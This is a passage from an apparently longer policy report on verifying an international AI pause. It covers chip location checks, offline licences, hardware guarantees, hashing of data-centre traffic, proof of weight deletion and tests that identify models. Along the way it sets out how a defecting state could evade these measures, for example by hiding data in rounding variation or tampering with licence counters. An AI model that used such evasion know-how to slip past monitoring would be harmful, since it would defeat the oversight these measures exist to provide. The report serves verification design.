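| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | What it needs from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Registration, and chips that report where they are |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | A safe way for staff to report or leave |
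| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Registration and enforcement |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Entry to the sites |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Control of internet providers |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Access to network data, or interception |

Rahman recommends the first four measures, but not speed caps, which would burden everyone else, or traffic monitoring, which is too easy to evade. He says no single measure defeats a determined state, but he thinks several together, along with ordinary intelligence work, would make secret training detectable again.

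MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, is more confident and calls it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. It gives three main reasons:

- Governments would have located most of the world's chips when the agreement began, so few would be left to hide.
- Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and one of them would probably talk.
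- Inspectors who entered one site might find evidence that led them to the others.

All three reasons depend on a working agreement. If a state stops cooperating before anyone has located its chips, the first reason fails, and the third fails once the state refuses visits. The second still holds, but it is weaker than MIRI suggests. In Rahman's later paper, the largest runs need thousands of sites rather than tens of thousands, and runs just above the strictest limit need only a few, which a government could staff with people it trusts.

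To fix the draft agreement, MIRI proposes a memory limit that would count a cluster as large if its chips had more memory than 16 H100s, even if they were slower. The summary says this would nearly double the cost of evasion, while Rahman's paper puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for one size of model. Both estimate that the developer would need about five times as many sites. That helps intelligence agencies, because more sites mean more purchases and more people who know. But the limit only determines which clusters a state must register, and a state that has stopped cooperating can ignore it.

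Financial investigators could spot a private company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips it couldn't account for. They would have more trouble with a government that took chips from its own factories and paid for them out of a secret budget. Outsiders could still detect the extra chips needed for scattered training by comparing supply with known holdings, if they had a good estimate of what those factories made.

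*The Closing Window* (2026) also discusses lowering the size at which clusters need monitoring, which would require more intrusive tracking, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. It acknowledges that skilled operators might evade the providers. Its last suggestion is to have intelligence agencies do the search, the only one of these measures that a state can't block by refusing access. If each site drew about 100 kilowatts, the agencies would have to pick the sites out from a country's ordinary businesses. With two million candidates, a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 20,000 innocent ones.

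## Devices and records installed before cooperation ends

Once a government stops cooperating, outsiders have great trouble finding chips they had not already located. They can more easily verify chips they know about, provided they fitted devices to them or stored records abroad while the state still allowed it. A hostile state will probably interfere with such equipment eventually, so its value depends on what happens after that interference.

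| Equipment | What happens when the state turns hostile | What the other parties still have |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and sensors with their own power and radio link | They keep reporting until the state removes or jams them | Fresh readings, for a while |
| Location checks, network taps, power meters | They fall silent | The last reading and the time of the break |
| Offline licences, compulsory software updates | The chips stop when the licence or update runs out | A limit on how much more the state can compute |
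| Codes for past data traffic, stored abroad | Nothing, because the state doesn't hold them | A way to check old records, if the state ever produces them |

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper on enforcing American export controls, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend cameras that prove their identity with a key stored in their hardware, so that nobody can substitute an AI-generated video. Each camera should also be in view of another, which would record any tampering. Laser scanners like those developed for nuclear safeguards could independently monitor the same racks. A government would find it hard to fake all of this at once, but one that no longer minds being noticed can cut off the electricity instead.

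### Location checks

The maker of an advanced AI chip stores a secret key in it, different for every chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and the signature proves which chip sent them. To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known address, or landmark, sends it a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

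d ≤ c × T / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and T is the time for the round trip. Suppose a company says that its chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore receives the reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip is then at most

300 × 8 / 2 = 1,200 km

from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. The chip can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

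The limit is loose, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 kilometres from Singapore. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum, and *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites an estimate of about 5 milliseconds for the extra delay at the edges of the network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Even so, these checks typically show which country a chip is in rather than which building.

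Engineers can get a tighter estimate of a chip's distance by assuming that signals travel at typical internet speeds and along typical routes. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with a fast private cable could then make a distant chip seem close. The speed-of-light limit doesn't have this weakness. To beat it, the smuggler would have to copy the chip's key into a computer near the landmark or take over the landmark itself.

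It is hard to decide where to put landmarks because the state being checked could seize any on its territory. A landmark beside a data center can narrow down the chips' location tightly, but it is exposed to that risk. A landmark across the border is safer, but if the data center is 1,500 kilometres inland, the landmark can't confine the chips to a radius smaller than 1,500 kilometres, so the state could move them a long way without anyone noticing.

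The owner of a chip can slow down its replies or block them altogether. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved, only that the check has failed to confirm where it is. Silence is also ambiguous for a single chip, but much less so for a large number. Failures during one of Meta's training runs, which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use for another purpose, suggest about one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours that a chip runs. A state with 100,000 chips should therefore expect about

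100,000 × 24 / 50,000 = 48

failures a day. If 20,000 chips fall silent in one afternoon, somebody has cut a cable, the power has failed, or the government has blocked the checks. Engineers would normally repair a cable or restore power within days. If chips at several distant sites stay silent for weeks, the government probably ordered it, but the silence doesn't show what it is using the chips for.

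Delay checks also miss chips that nobody has plugged in yet, such as those in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a cruder method for these. The inspectorate picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. If 2 percent of a large stock has gone missing, a request for 150 chips has a

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of including at least one that the owner can't produce. A state that has stopped cooperating will ignore the request, but regular requests before then would keep the baseline recent.

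### American legislation and Nvidia's software

A working location check is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to write the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. They say it would take about a year to introduce, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allowed two to four years. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in.

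The US Congress has been considering making something like this compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's text leaves the method to the Commerce Department, though news reports often describe the bill as a tracking law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the passage, which also accepts "periodic on-site audits", and points out that these needn't be unannounced. The text doesn't require a remote off-switch, and it gives the department up to a year to impose the rules.

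The chip industry's association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its staff privately told Congressman Bill Foster that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm it.

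Nvidia's later behaviour makes his account more believable. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which US officials could use for audits. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose approval was needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill gave that approval on 3 December. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

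These measures would help the United States track American chips abroad. They would not give other governments access to the readings or show what the United States has at home, so they are not yet a system for checking an agreement between states.

### Offline licences

A location check at best reveals that something is wrong. An offline licence also limits how long a state can use its chips afterwards. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out a minimal design that a manufacturer might be able to add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that starts and controls a chip. It works as follows:

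1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips. This can be done by email, so the chips themselves don't need an internet connection.
2. The regulator issues a small signed file for each chip. The file states the chip's number, the licence's own number and how many clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work, the chip may run.
3. When the chip starts, its firmware checks the signature and both numbers. It then records the licence as used, so that the owner can't enter it twice.
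4. The allowance falls as the chip runs.
5. At zero the chip halts and its firmware looks for another licence. If there is none, the chip does no further work until the owner supplies one.

Petrie gives the example of a licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use it up in just under a week.

The regulator can shut down the chip by no longer issuing licences. This doesn't require contact with the chip, so a state can't prevent it by disconnecting its data centers. An order to shut down would be much weaker, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the order. The owner can't forge a signed licence unless it steals the regulator's key.

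The length of a licence therefore sets how much a defecting state can still compute. If it breaks off just after a renewal, its chips can perform

C = N × s × u × L × (1 + k)

operations, where N × s × u is, as before, the number of operations the chips achieve per second, L the length of a licence and k the number of spare licences stored for each chip. The table assumes 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed with no spares. It compares the result with the limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

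| Licence length | Operations still possible | Multiple of the draft limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 24 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 100 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 310 |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 |

The licences would have to expire in under seven hours to keep a stock of this size below the draft limit. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a one-month licence would be only slightly too long. The regulator could also renew a few chips' licences each day instead of all at once. The average licence would then be half used whenever the state stopped cooperating, which would roughly halve the computation the chips could still do.

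A state planning to defect could undo much of this by saving a few unused licences for each chip. In Petrie's simplest version, a chip that is switched off loses the rest of its current licence, but an unused licence never expires because it counts cycles rather than days. The regulator could guard against stockpiling by refusing to issue a new licence until the chip has sent a signed report that it used the last one.

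Short licences also cause problems for honest owners. If the regulator's office closes for a day, chips on one-day licences stop. The chip's memory may also limit how short licences can be. The safest place to record used licences is in tiny fuses that can't be reset, and Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need licences of at least 18 days to last five years. He also describes a way round this limit, in which the chip sends a new request containing a random number each time it starts, but this requires more frequent contact with the regulator.

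### Guarantees built into the hardware

An offline licence can switch a chip on or off but can't be used to distinguish a prohibited training run from other work, such as weather forecasting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device, a small second processor that would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, with both inside a sealed case. This guarantee processor could monitor all the data going in and out and produce signed receipts for the work done. By adding up receipts from many chips, it could confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

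If someone opened the case, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret keys. The chip could also destroy itself by burning out microscopic fuses. The designers want the sensors to be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the self-destruction remotely.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a maximum size for training runs. To stop owners from keeping old rules, it could block the chip unless they installed updates regularly, for example every three months. As with a 90-day licence, the hundred thousand chips in the table would keep running for up to three months after the break, but still under the old rules if nobody had found a way around them.

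Petrie and colleagues describe a gentler arrangement that would give the other parties some warning. A state could bind its own chips to a rule that even it couldn't lift for a fixed time, and promise to renew the commitment well before it expires. For example, each commitment might last twelve months, with renewal due after six. If the state failed to renew, the others would have six months to react while its chips were still under the rule.

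The protection covers only chips that have the device. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with its own factories could leave such an agreement gradually by making ordinary chips again.

A flaw in the device could do more damage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a state that found a way round the rules would have a bigger advantage than in an agreement without enforcement, because its rivals' chips would still obey them. Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state and winning an AI race is worth 1.5, while losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a defector has a 75 percent chance of winning and the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, defecting is worth

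0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is about the same as staying. Petrie and colleagues give similar numbers as rough thresholds for a stable agreement. If a secret flaw raised the chance of winning to 95 percent, the value of defecting would rise to about 1.28.

### What engineers have built

Most of these devices are still designs.

| Technology | Stage reached | Next step or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
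| Location checks | Rudimentary H100 prototype, Nvidia's software on sale | Landmarks that all parties trust |
| Offline licences in firmware | Petrie's paper design | He estimated 3 months for a first version and 6 for a sturdier one |
| Slowing a chip instead of stopping it | Ten methods evaluated, four of them very effective | Chip makers have to adopt them |
| Counting operations on the chip | The H100 already has counters for its own use | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
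| Flexible guarantees | Concept, with related features in existing chips | Several years of research, mainly on security |

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes four methods of slowing a chip by restricting its memory, for example by making its cache (a small store of data close to the processor) smaller or slower to reach. A slowed chip might still be good enough for ordinary work, so a regulator could respond to a missed deadline by slowing chips instead of shutting them all down.

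The estimates for counting operations cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) imply that, even if chip makers began work on operation counters now, a state that broke an agreement before the early 2030s would probably still have many chips without them.

It may also be too late to protect chips that customers already have. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 has the features an offline licence needs, including a safeguard that stops owners from reinstalling old firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this safeguard is probably not secure enough, so licences may need new chips. A government that already wanted to leave an agreement would also have little reason to install the licensing update.

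All of these devices are weaker because the state possesses the chips. It can hire specialists, buy laboratory equipment and ruin hundreds of chips while learning to defeat the protection. The specialists might tamper with the wires that carry the usage count, disable the mechanism that halts the chip, or extract the chip's secret key. Petrie thinks such attacks could be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If 100 technicians could each alter ten chips a day, they would need 100 days for 100,000 chips, and an unannounced visit during that time might expose the work. A software flaw would be far worse because the state could use it to remove the restrictions on every chip almost at once.

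Devices inside a chip may still be more effective than inspecting it from the outside. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers, which can't answer a cryptographic challenge. The devices would hinder smugglers and careless companies, but nobody has shown publicly that they could withstand a year of attacks by a large state with the chips in its own laboratories.

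### Codes for data traffic

Records can be stored outside the state's control. In a proposal published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Cankaya and colleagues suggest that equipment at a data center compute short codes, called hashes, for all data entering and leaving it. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. An auditor could therefore keep the hashes without learning the state's secrets. States could also deposit hashes of model weights with an auditor.

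The equipment would sit where the cables enter the data center and would handle the traffic in four steps:

1. It rewrites the unused parts of each data packet and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to hide messages in their format or timing.
2. It computes a code for each batch of packets and sends only the codes to the auditor. An optical splitter gives the state a copy of this signal, so that it can make sure nothing else goes out.
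3. The state stores the original data.
4. Later the auditor picks some codes and demands the originals. The state sends them to a closed facility, which recomputes the codes and repeats the work to see whether the same inputs give the same outputs.

Each side can watch the signals on the fibres, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied. This avoids one of the main difficulties with guarantee processors.

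Storage would be affordable. A cluster of 100,000 chips that produces 2,000 tokens a second on each chip (a token is a short piece of text) generates 200 million tokens a second. If every token goes out in a message of 200 bytes, the state has to keep

2 × 10⁸ × 200 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes

a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Cankaya and colleagues consider this a pessimistic upper limit that better data management could reduce by several orders of magnitude.

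The batches must not be too small. If each code covered one token, an auditor could compute the codes for all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up which one the model had produced. A single specialised chip could test every plausible sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. The researchers suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each code over many messages.

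Data could still leak out. When a facility repeats an AI model's work, rounding differences sometimes change the results slightly, so the checks have to allow some variation. A dishonest operator could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of secret data in every token. A cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the work more exactly would prevent most of this leakage, and developers have made progress on doing so. The researchers call the proposal "conceptual for now". It also depends on someone physically watching the building for hidden cables and transmitters.

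### What the records prove later

If the state lets inspectors back after a year and produces original data that matches the codes, they know it is the unedited data that passed through the cables before the break. They could also repeat a random sample of the work to check whether the data centers had been doing what the state declared.

Inspectors would also need to account for the chips' time. If the records explain only 60 percent of the work a cluster could have done, the other 40 percent may have been idle time, or it may have gone into a secret training run whose results never left the building. If the records explain nearly all of the capacity, a large secret run becomes unlikely. But the records don't cover the time after the state disconnected the equipment, which is often the period inspectors most want to know about.

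The state may also destroy the originals or refuse to hand them over, as Iran did with its camera recordings. The auditor then still has the codes and their arrival times. If each code covers a fixed number of packets, the auditor can estimate the cluster's hourly traffic. A sharp fall in outgoing traffic a month before the break might mean that the state had switched from serving customers to training a model, or only that it had lost customers. The codes also prove that the originals once existed, though officials could still claim that a fire or an air strike destroyed them.

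A copy in a neutral country would solve part of this problem. At the estimated price of hard drives, a state that can afford the data center can easily afford a second copy. The state would encrypt the copy first. If only the state had the key, the copy would be useless once it refused to cooperate. The parties could instead split the key among the state, the host country and the inspectorate so that any two of them could open the copy. Most governments would be reluctant to store all their AI traffic abroad on those terms, but they might accept it for a few declared sites or for records that expire after a year.

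### The objection from sovereignty

Most technical studies don't ask whether a government would accept such devices. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, explicitly leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their assessment. But a device that lets one country switch off another's chips is a means of coercion, whatever its stated purpose. The controlling government could withhold licences during a trade dispute or war, and the other country's banks and hospitals might depend on the same chips as its AI laboratories.

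On 31 July 2025, before any such device was compulsory, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator referred to American calls for tracking and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature".

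Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch and urged American politicians not to require them, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (BusinessLive, *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors*, 2025). The Chinese regulator treated tracking and shutdown as parts of one threat, although a location check doesn't shut a chip down.

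China's more recent complaints are about export rules rather than tracking. In November 2026 its foreign ministry called new American restrictions "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). On 4 December it warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). A foreign off-switch inside Chinese data centers would presumably provoke a reaction at least as strong.

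Supporters of these devices have several replies, one of which is to share control of the keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, notes that whoever holds the key that signs licences in effect governs, and suggests dividing the key among representatives or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise discuss having a set number of parties approve each update. For example, five governments could hold keys, including the one whose chips are at stake, which would always sign for itself.

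| Signatures a licence needs | How many of the other four must refuse to stop the chips |
|---|---|
| 1 | They can't stop them |
| 2 | All 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

If a chip licence needs signatures from all five governments, any rival among them can shut the state's chips down by refusing to sign. If it needs only two, one loyal ally can keep a cheating state licensed for years. Three looks like a reasonable compromise, but much depends on which three governments join China and the United States, because those two would each try to fill the places with friends. The parties would also have to share control of the chip maker's own key, because anyone who held it alone could release firmware that ignores licences.

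Another reply is to make the devices reciprocal. If only exported American chips carry them, the United States can restrain its customers while its own data centers remain unrestricted. In an agreement between equals, every party's chips would have the same device. Each side could study the device's design and take sample chips apart to check that they match it. Each would then risk losing its own chips if it cut off the other's, which should discourage frivolous use. The country that manufactures the chips would still find it easier to hide something in them.

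A third party, such as a neutral country, could also hold three months of spare licences for every chip and release them if it judged that a key-holder had refused a renewal for political reasons. That would give the affected state time to negotiate. But releasing them to a real violator would let it use its chips for another three months, so the neutral country would have to decide quickly whether the refusal was political.

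Petrie and colleagues admit that worldwide controls on computing would have "significant potential for abuse", and suggest two ways to limit it. Chips whose licences had run out could fall back on a permanent set of allowed uses, such as work on small clusters or with approved models, so that hospitals and universities could keep using them. Or the devices could confirm what the chips had done without being able to stop them. That would remove the threat of coercion, but a state that left the agreement would keep all its computing power, and the other parties would only stop receiving signed reports.

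China's decisions may settle much of this before any negotiation starts. According to Anews, Alibaba is training the next version of its main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. American devices would therefore cover a shrinking share of China's computing power, and only Beijing could have similar devices fitted to Chinese companies' chips.

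## Checking declared model weights

If a licence stops a chip, the state can still copy the weights of the model that was running on it to other machines, or store them until it has some. Weights are the hardest part of a declaration to check, even while inspectors are in the country. Most of the available tests require the state to hand over the weights or let outsiders query the model.

### A trillion numbers on a portable drive

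The French company Mistral (2026) gives the size of its Large 4 model as 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up

1.05 × 10¹² × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes

Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which would easily hold the model's weights. Someone with a 10-gigabit internet connection could send the file abroad in 14 minutes.

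To use the model, an operator has to load all the weights into the memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and

1,050 / 80 ≈ 13.1

so the operator needs at least 14 chips merely to hold the weights. Operators can change the size of the file by storing each number more or less precisely. Coarser rounding, known as quantization, saves memory but usually makes the model slightly worse.

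| Bytes per parameter | File size | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 terabytes | 27 |
| 1 | 1.05 terabytes | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 terabytes | 7 |

Fourteen chips leave only 70 gigabytes for the model's working data, so an operator would more likely use two standard eight-chip servers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so a state could run a secret copy of a model this size without exceeding the threshold.

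How much the state could do with the model depends on how many chips it has. Suppose each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, which is probably optimistic for such a big model. At that rate, 16 chips could serve 640 people or software agents at 50 tokens a second each, and 100,000 chips could serve four million. A few hundred agents might be enough for a hacking campaign.

Weights are also harder to trace than chips. They have no serial numbers, no factory has a record of shipping them, and a stored copy uses no electricity.

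### Four claims about a model

A government can make four different claims about weights, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What could establish it with cooperation | What could establish it without cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| "We hold this model" | The state runs the model in a closed room with no outside connection | A public service, a leaked file or an informant |
| "This is the model we declared" | Inspectors compare the file with a code that the state lodged earlier, and repeat some of the model's work | The same comparison with a leaked file, or questions to a public service |
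| "We hold no other" | Nothing proves it, though interviews and records of chip use can make it more believable | Nothing proves it, though a leak or an informant can disprove it |
| "We have deleted it" | Inspectors can confirm that a particular device is empty | Nothing proves it, though a surviving copy can disprove it |

The closed room matters because a computer with an outside connection could pass the inspectors' questions to somebody else's model and return its answers.

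A state can prove that it holds a model by producing a working copy, but it can't prove in a similar way that it has deleted the model. If it wipes one copy in front of inspectors, it could still have another in a safe. The wiped drive would look the same either way, so even the most thorough examination of it can't show whether the state has kept the model.

The claim to hold no other model fails for the same reason, since inspectors can't examine a drive they don't know about. Even on the drives they do examine, an encrypted file looks like random data, and the state could say it contains military records or nothing at all. Inspectors would also have a lot of storage to search. If each of the 12,500 servers in a data center with 100,000 chips has 30 terabytes, the building has room for about 357,000 copies of a model the size of Large 4.

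### Proof of deletion

Inspectors can at least make sure that a single device is empty, for example by sending it as much random data as it can store and then asking for all of it back. A two-terabyte drive that returns two terabytes of random data has no room left for the model. But *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) points out that such methods commonly assume the device gets no outside help. A drive that could send the random data to another computer and fetch it back on demand would pass the test with the model still on it.

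An ordinary delete command proves much less, especially on flash storage, the type in most portable drives. When someone overwrites a file, the drive usually writes the new data elsewhere and leaves the old data in place until it needs the space. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable check is to read every physical block, which takes an enormous amount of time and money. Inspectors would do better to watch the state shred the drive, though the state could still have a copy of the weights elsewhere.

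A more promising approach is to control the copies from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes three ways to do this:

- The developer keeps the weights inside one data center, with security strict enough to stop its own staff from taking them out.
- The developer encrypts the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. Destroying the keys would then disable every encrypted copy.
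- A monitored data center carries out a small part of the model's work, such as one of its layers, so no copy can run without contacting it.

If the monitored data center were abroad, its host could cut off a state that stopped cooperating, and every copy of the model would stop working. The paper calls this idea speculative and notes that the missing part would have to be very hard to reproduce. However, a state with all the other layers could probably train a replacement. With encryption, the chips may not be secure enough to protect the keys. A single unprotected copy from before the arrangement began would defeat all three methods.

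### Cryptographic commitments

With a cryptographic commitment, a state can fix the contents of its declaration without revealing them. For model weights it would work as follows:

1. The parties agree on a standard file format, because the same weights saved in a different layout would give a different code.
2. When a training run ends, the state computes a hash of the finished file. A common type is 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file.
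3. The state signs the hash and lodges it, with the date, with the inspectorate and several governments.
4. It also lodges hashes of the training program, the data and the checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved during training.
5. Later, the inspectors ask for the finished file. The state brings it to a closed facility, which computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file is the one that the state committed to.
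6. The facility repeats a few stretches of the training, each from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the saved versions. This ties the file to the declared training run.

The chance that a different file has the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The state can also divide the file into blocks and combine the blocks' hashes into one, so that inspectors can test individual blocks. If 1 percent of the blocks differ from the committed version, a random sample of 300 blocks has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that differs.

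Chips could eventually do much of this checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a protected area on the chip that computes the hash of the weights it is running and signs the result. Inspectors could then check that a company's customers are using the same model that passed its safety tests. The paper estimates that this would take one to four years to develop. In 2025, Nvidia's version for the H100 protected only models that ran on a single chip, whereas Large 4 would need at least 14.

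A commitment has several blind spots:

- Every copy of a file has the same hash, so the state could have one copy or a thousand.
- Inspectors can't tell from two different hashes whether the files are nearly identical or unrelated, and a state could show them the old file while using an improved version.
- A model that the state never declared has no hash to compare.
- The state could commit to a weak model, or to a file of meaningless numbers, and nobody would know until inspectors ran it.

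After a state stops cooperating, it will presumably refuse to bring the file to the facility. The hash is still useful if a defector brings out a copy of the weights or hackers publish them, because anyone can hash the leaked file and compare the result. This requires the state to have computed its hash from the file alone. Cryptographers often add a secret random number before hashing, which stops others from guessing the contents. Nobody could guess a trillion secret weights, so an agreement could forbid adding the random number. Other governments would then also notice if a state had declared an exact copy of a published model as its own work.

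### Identifying a model from its answers

If a state offers its model to the public or to foreign customers, outsiders can query it without seeing the weights. Most research on testing models this way is meant for customers who suspect a seller has substituted a cheaper model. In an earlier study that Bruckner cites, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't fit Meta's own weights.

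Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet", usually eight times each. Models often agree, but each has habits that set it apart. One that says "petrichor" where most others say "lavender" tends to say it again. To identify an unknown model, Parikh calculates a score for each of the 94 candidates:

score = Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

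The sum runs over all the answers. For each answer, n is the number of times the candidate had given it before, N is the number of times Parikh had asked the candidate that question, and V is one more than the number of different answers given across all the models. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a candidate out. The method picks the candidate with the highest score.

The method picked the right model 54.5 percent of the time with ten answers and 92.5 percent of the time with forty. Random guessing would succeed about 1 percent of the time. Operators can lower the accuracy with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each question. Two harmless system prompts lowered it by between 6 and 16 percentage points. Parikh also tested 96 commercial services for $7.20, and 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One that claimed to run Llama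 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4.

The method always picks one of its 94 known models, so it would label a secret model as whichever of them the secret model most resembled. Parikh mentions another method, FLIPS, that allows for unknown models. It relies on the patterns each model produces when asked for random sequences of two symbols, and it was right 90 percent of the time across 237 configurations.

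Inspectors would more often want to know whether a service runs the model a state has declared. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested this with 165 models by asking for random choices, such as numbers, colours and cities, in four languages. He split each model's answers into two halves, then measured how far each half was from the other and from halves of other models' answers. In a real audit, one half would come from a trusted reference copy and the other from the service under test. The equal error rate was 7.3 percent, meaning that with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. Bruckner had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning he couldn't switch off, including some companies' leading models.

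Good results on familiar models may not carry over to new ones. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined a method that compares how services split the same text into tokens. The method worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On a fresh set, it applied to only half the cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

Bruckner argues that a dishonest seller who imitated the claimed model's answers to every such question would in effect have to run that model, which would remove the savings. But a state could afford to run the declared model for the public and use a better one in secret, so questioning the public service would confirm only which model that service runs.

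### Testing where a model came from

A state might present a stolen model as its own work, or train a declared model further without declaring the result. Researchers have developed several ways to test whether one model derives from another.

The most direct check is to compare the two sets of weights. Training begins from random numbers, so two models that started from different numbers should resemble each other no more than chance would produce. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test and uses it to confirm that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B. The test can also find a connection when someone has copied only parts of a model.

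Without the weights, examiners have to rely on the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares how a suspect model, its supposed parent, and a group of unrelated models answer many random prompts. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent much more often than the unrelated models do, it probably derives from that parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to several ancestors at once. It tests its method on 455 models, but the largest had only 3 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on one with a trillion.

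A third kind of evidence is what a model has memorized. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's memorization of documents reflects the order in which the original model was trained on them. The test requires at least part of the original model's training data, and either a lot of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models. While it is still cooperating, a state could submit the order in which its model was trained on some public documents, such as Wikipedia articles.

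*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) says that tests based on a model's answers are generally less reliable than tests that use its weights, because answers vary more. Some methods use more access than the answers but less than the weights. One of these is REEF, described in *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026). It compares the signals inside two models as they process the same text, and is meant to recognise a model after further training or compression. But an operator who grants that much access could usually provide the weights too.

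Further training affects the tests very differently.

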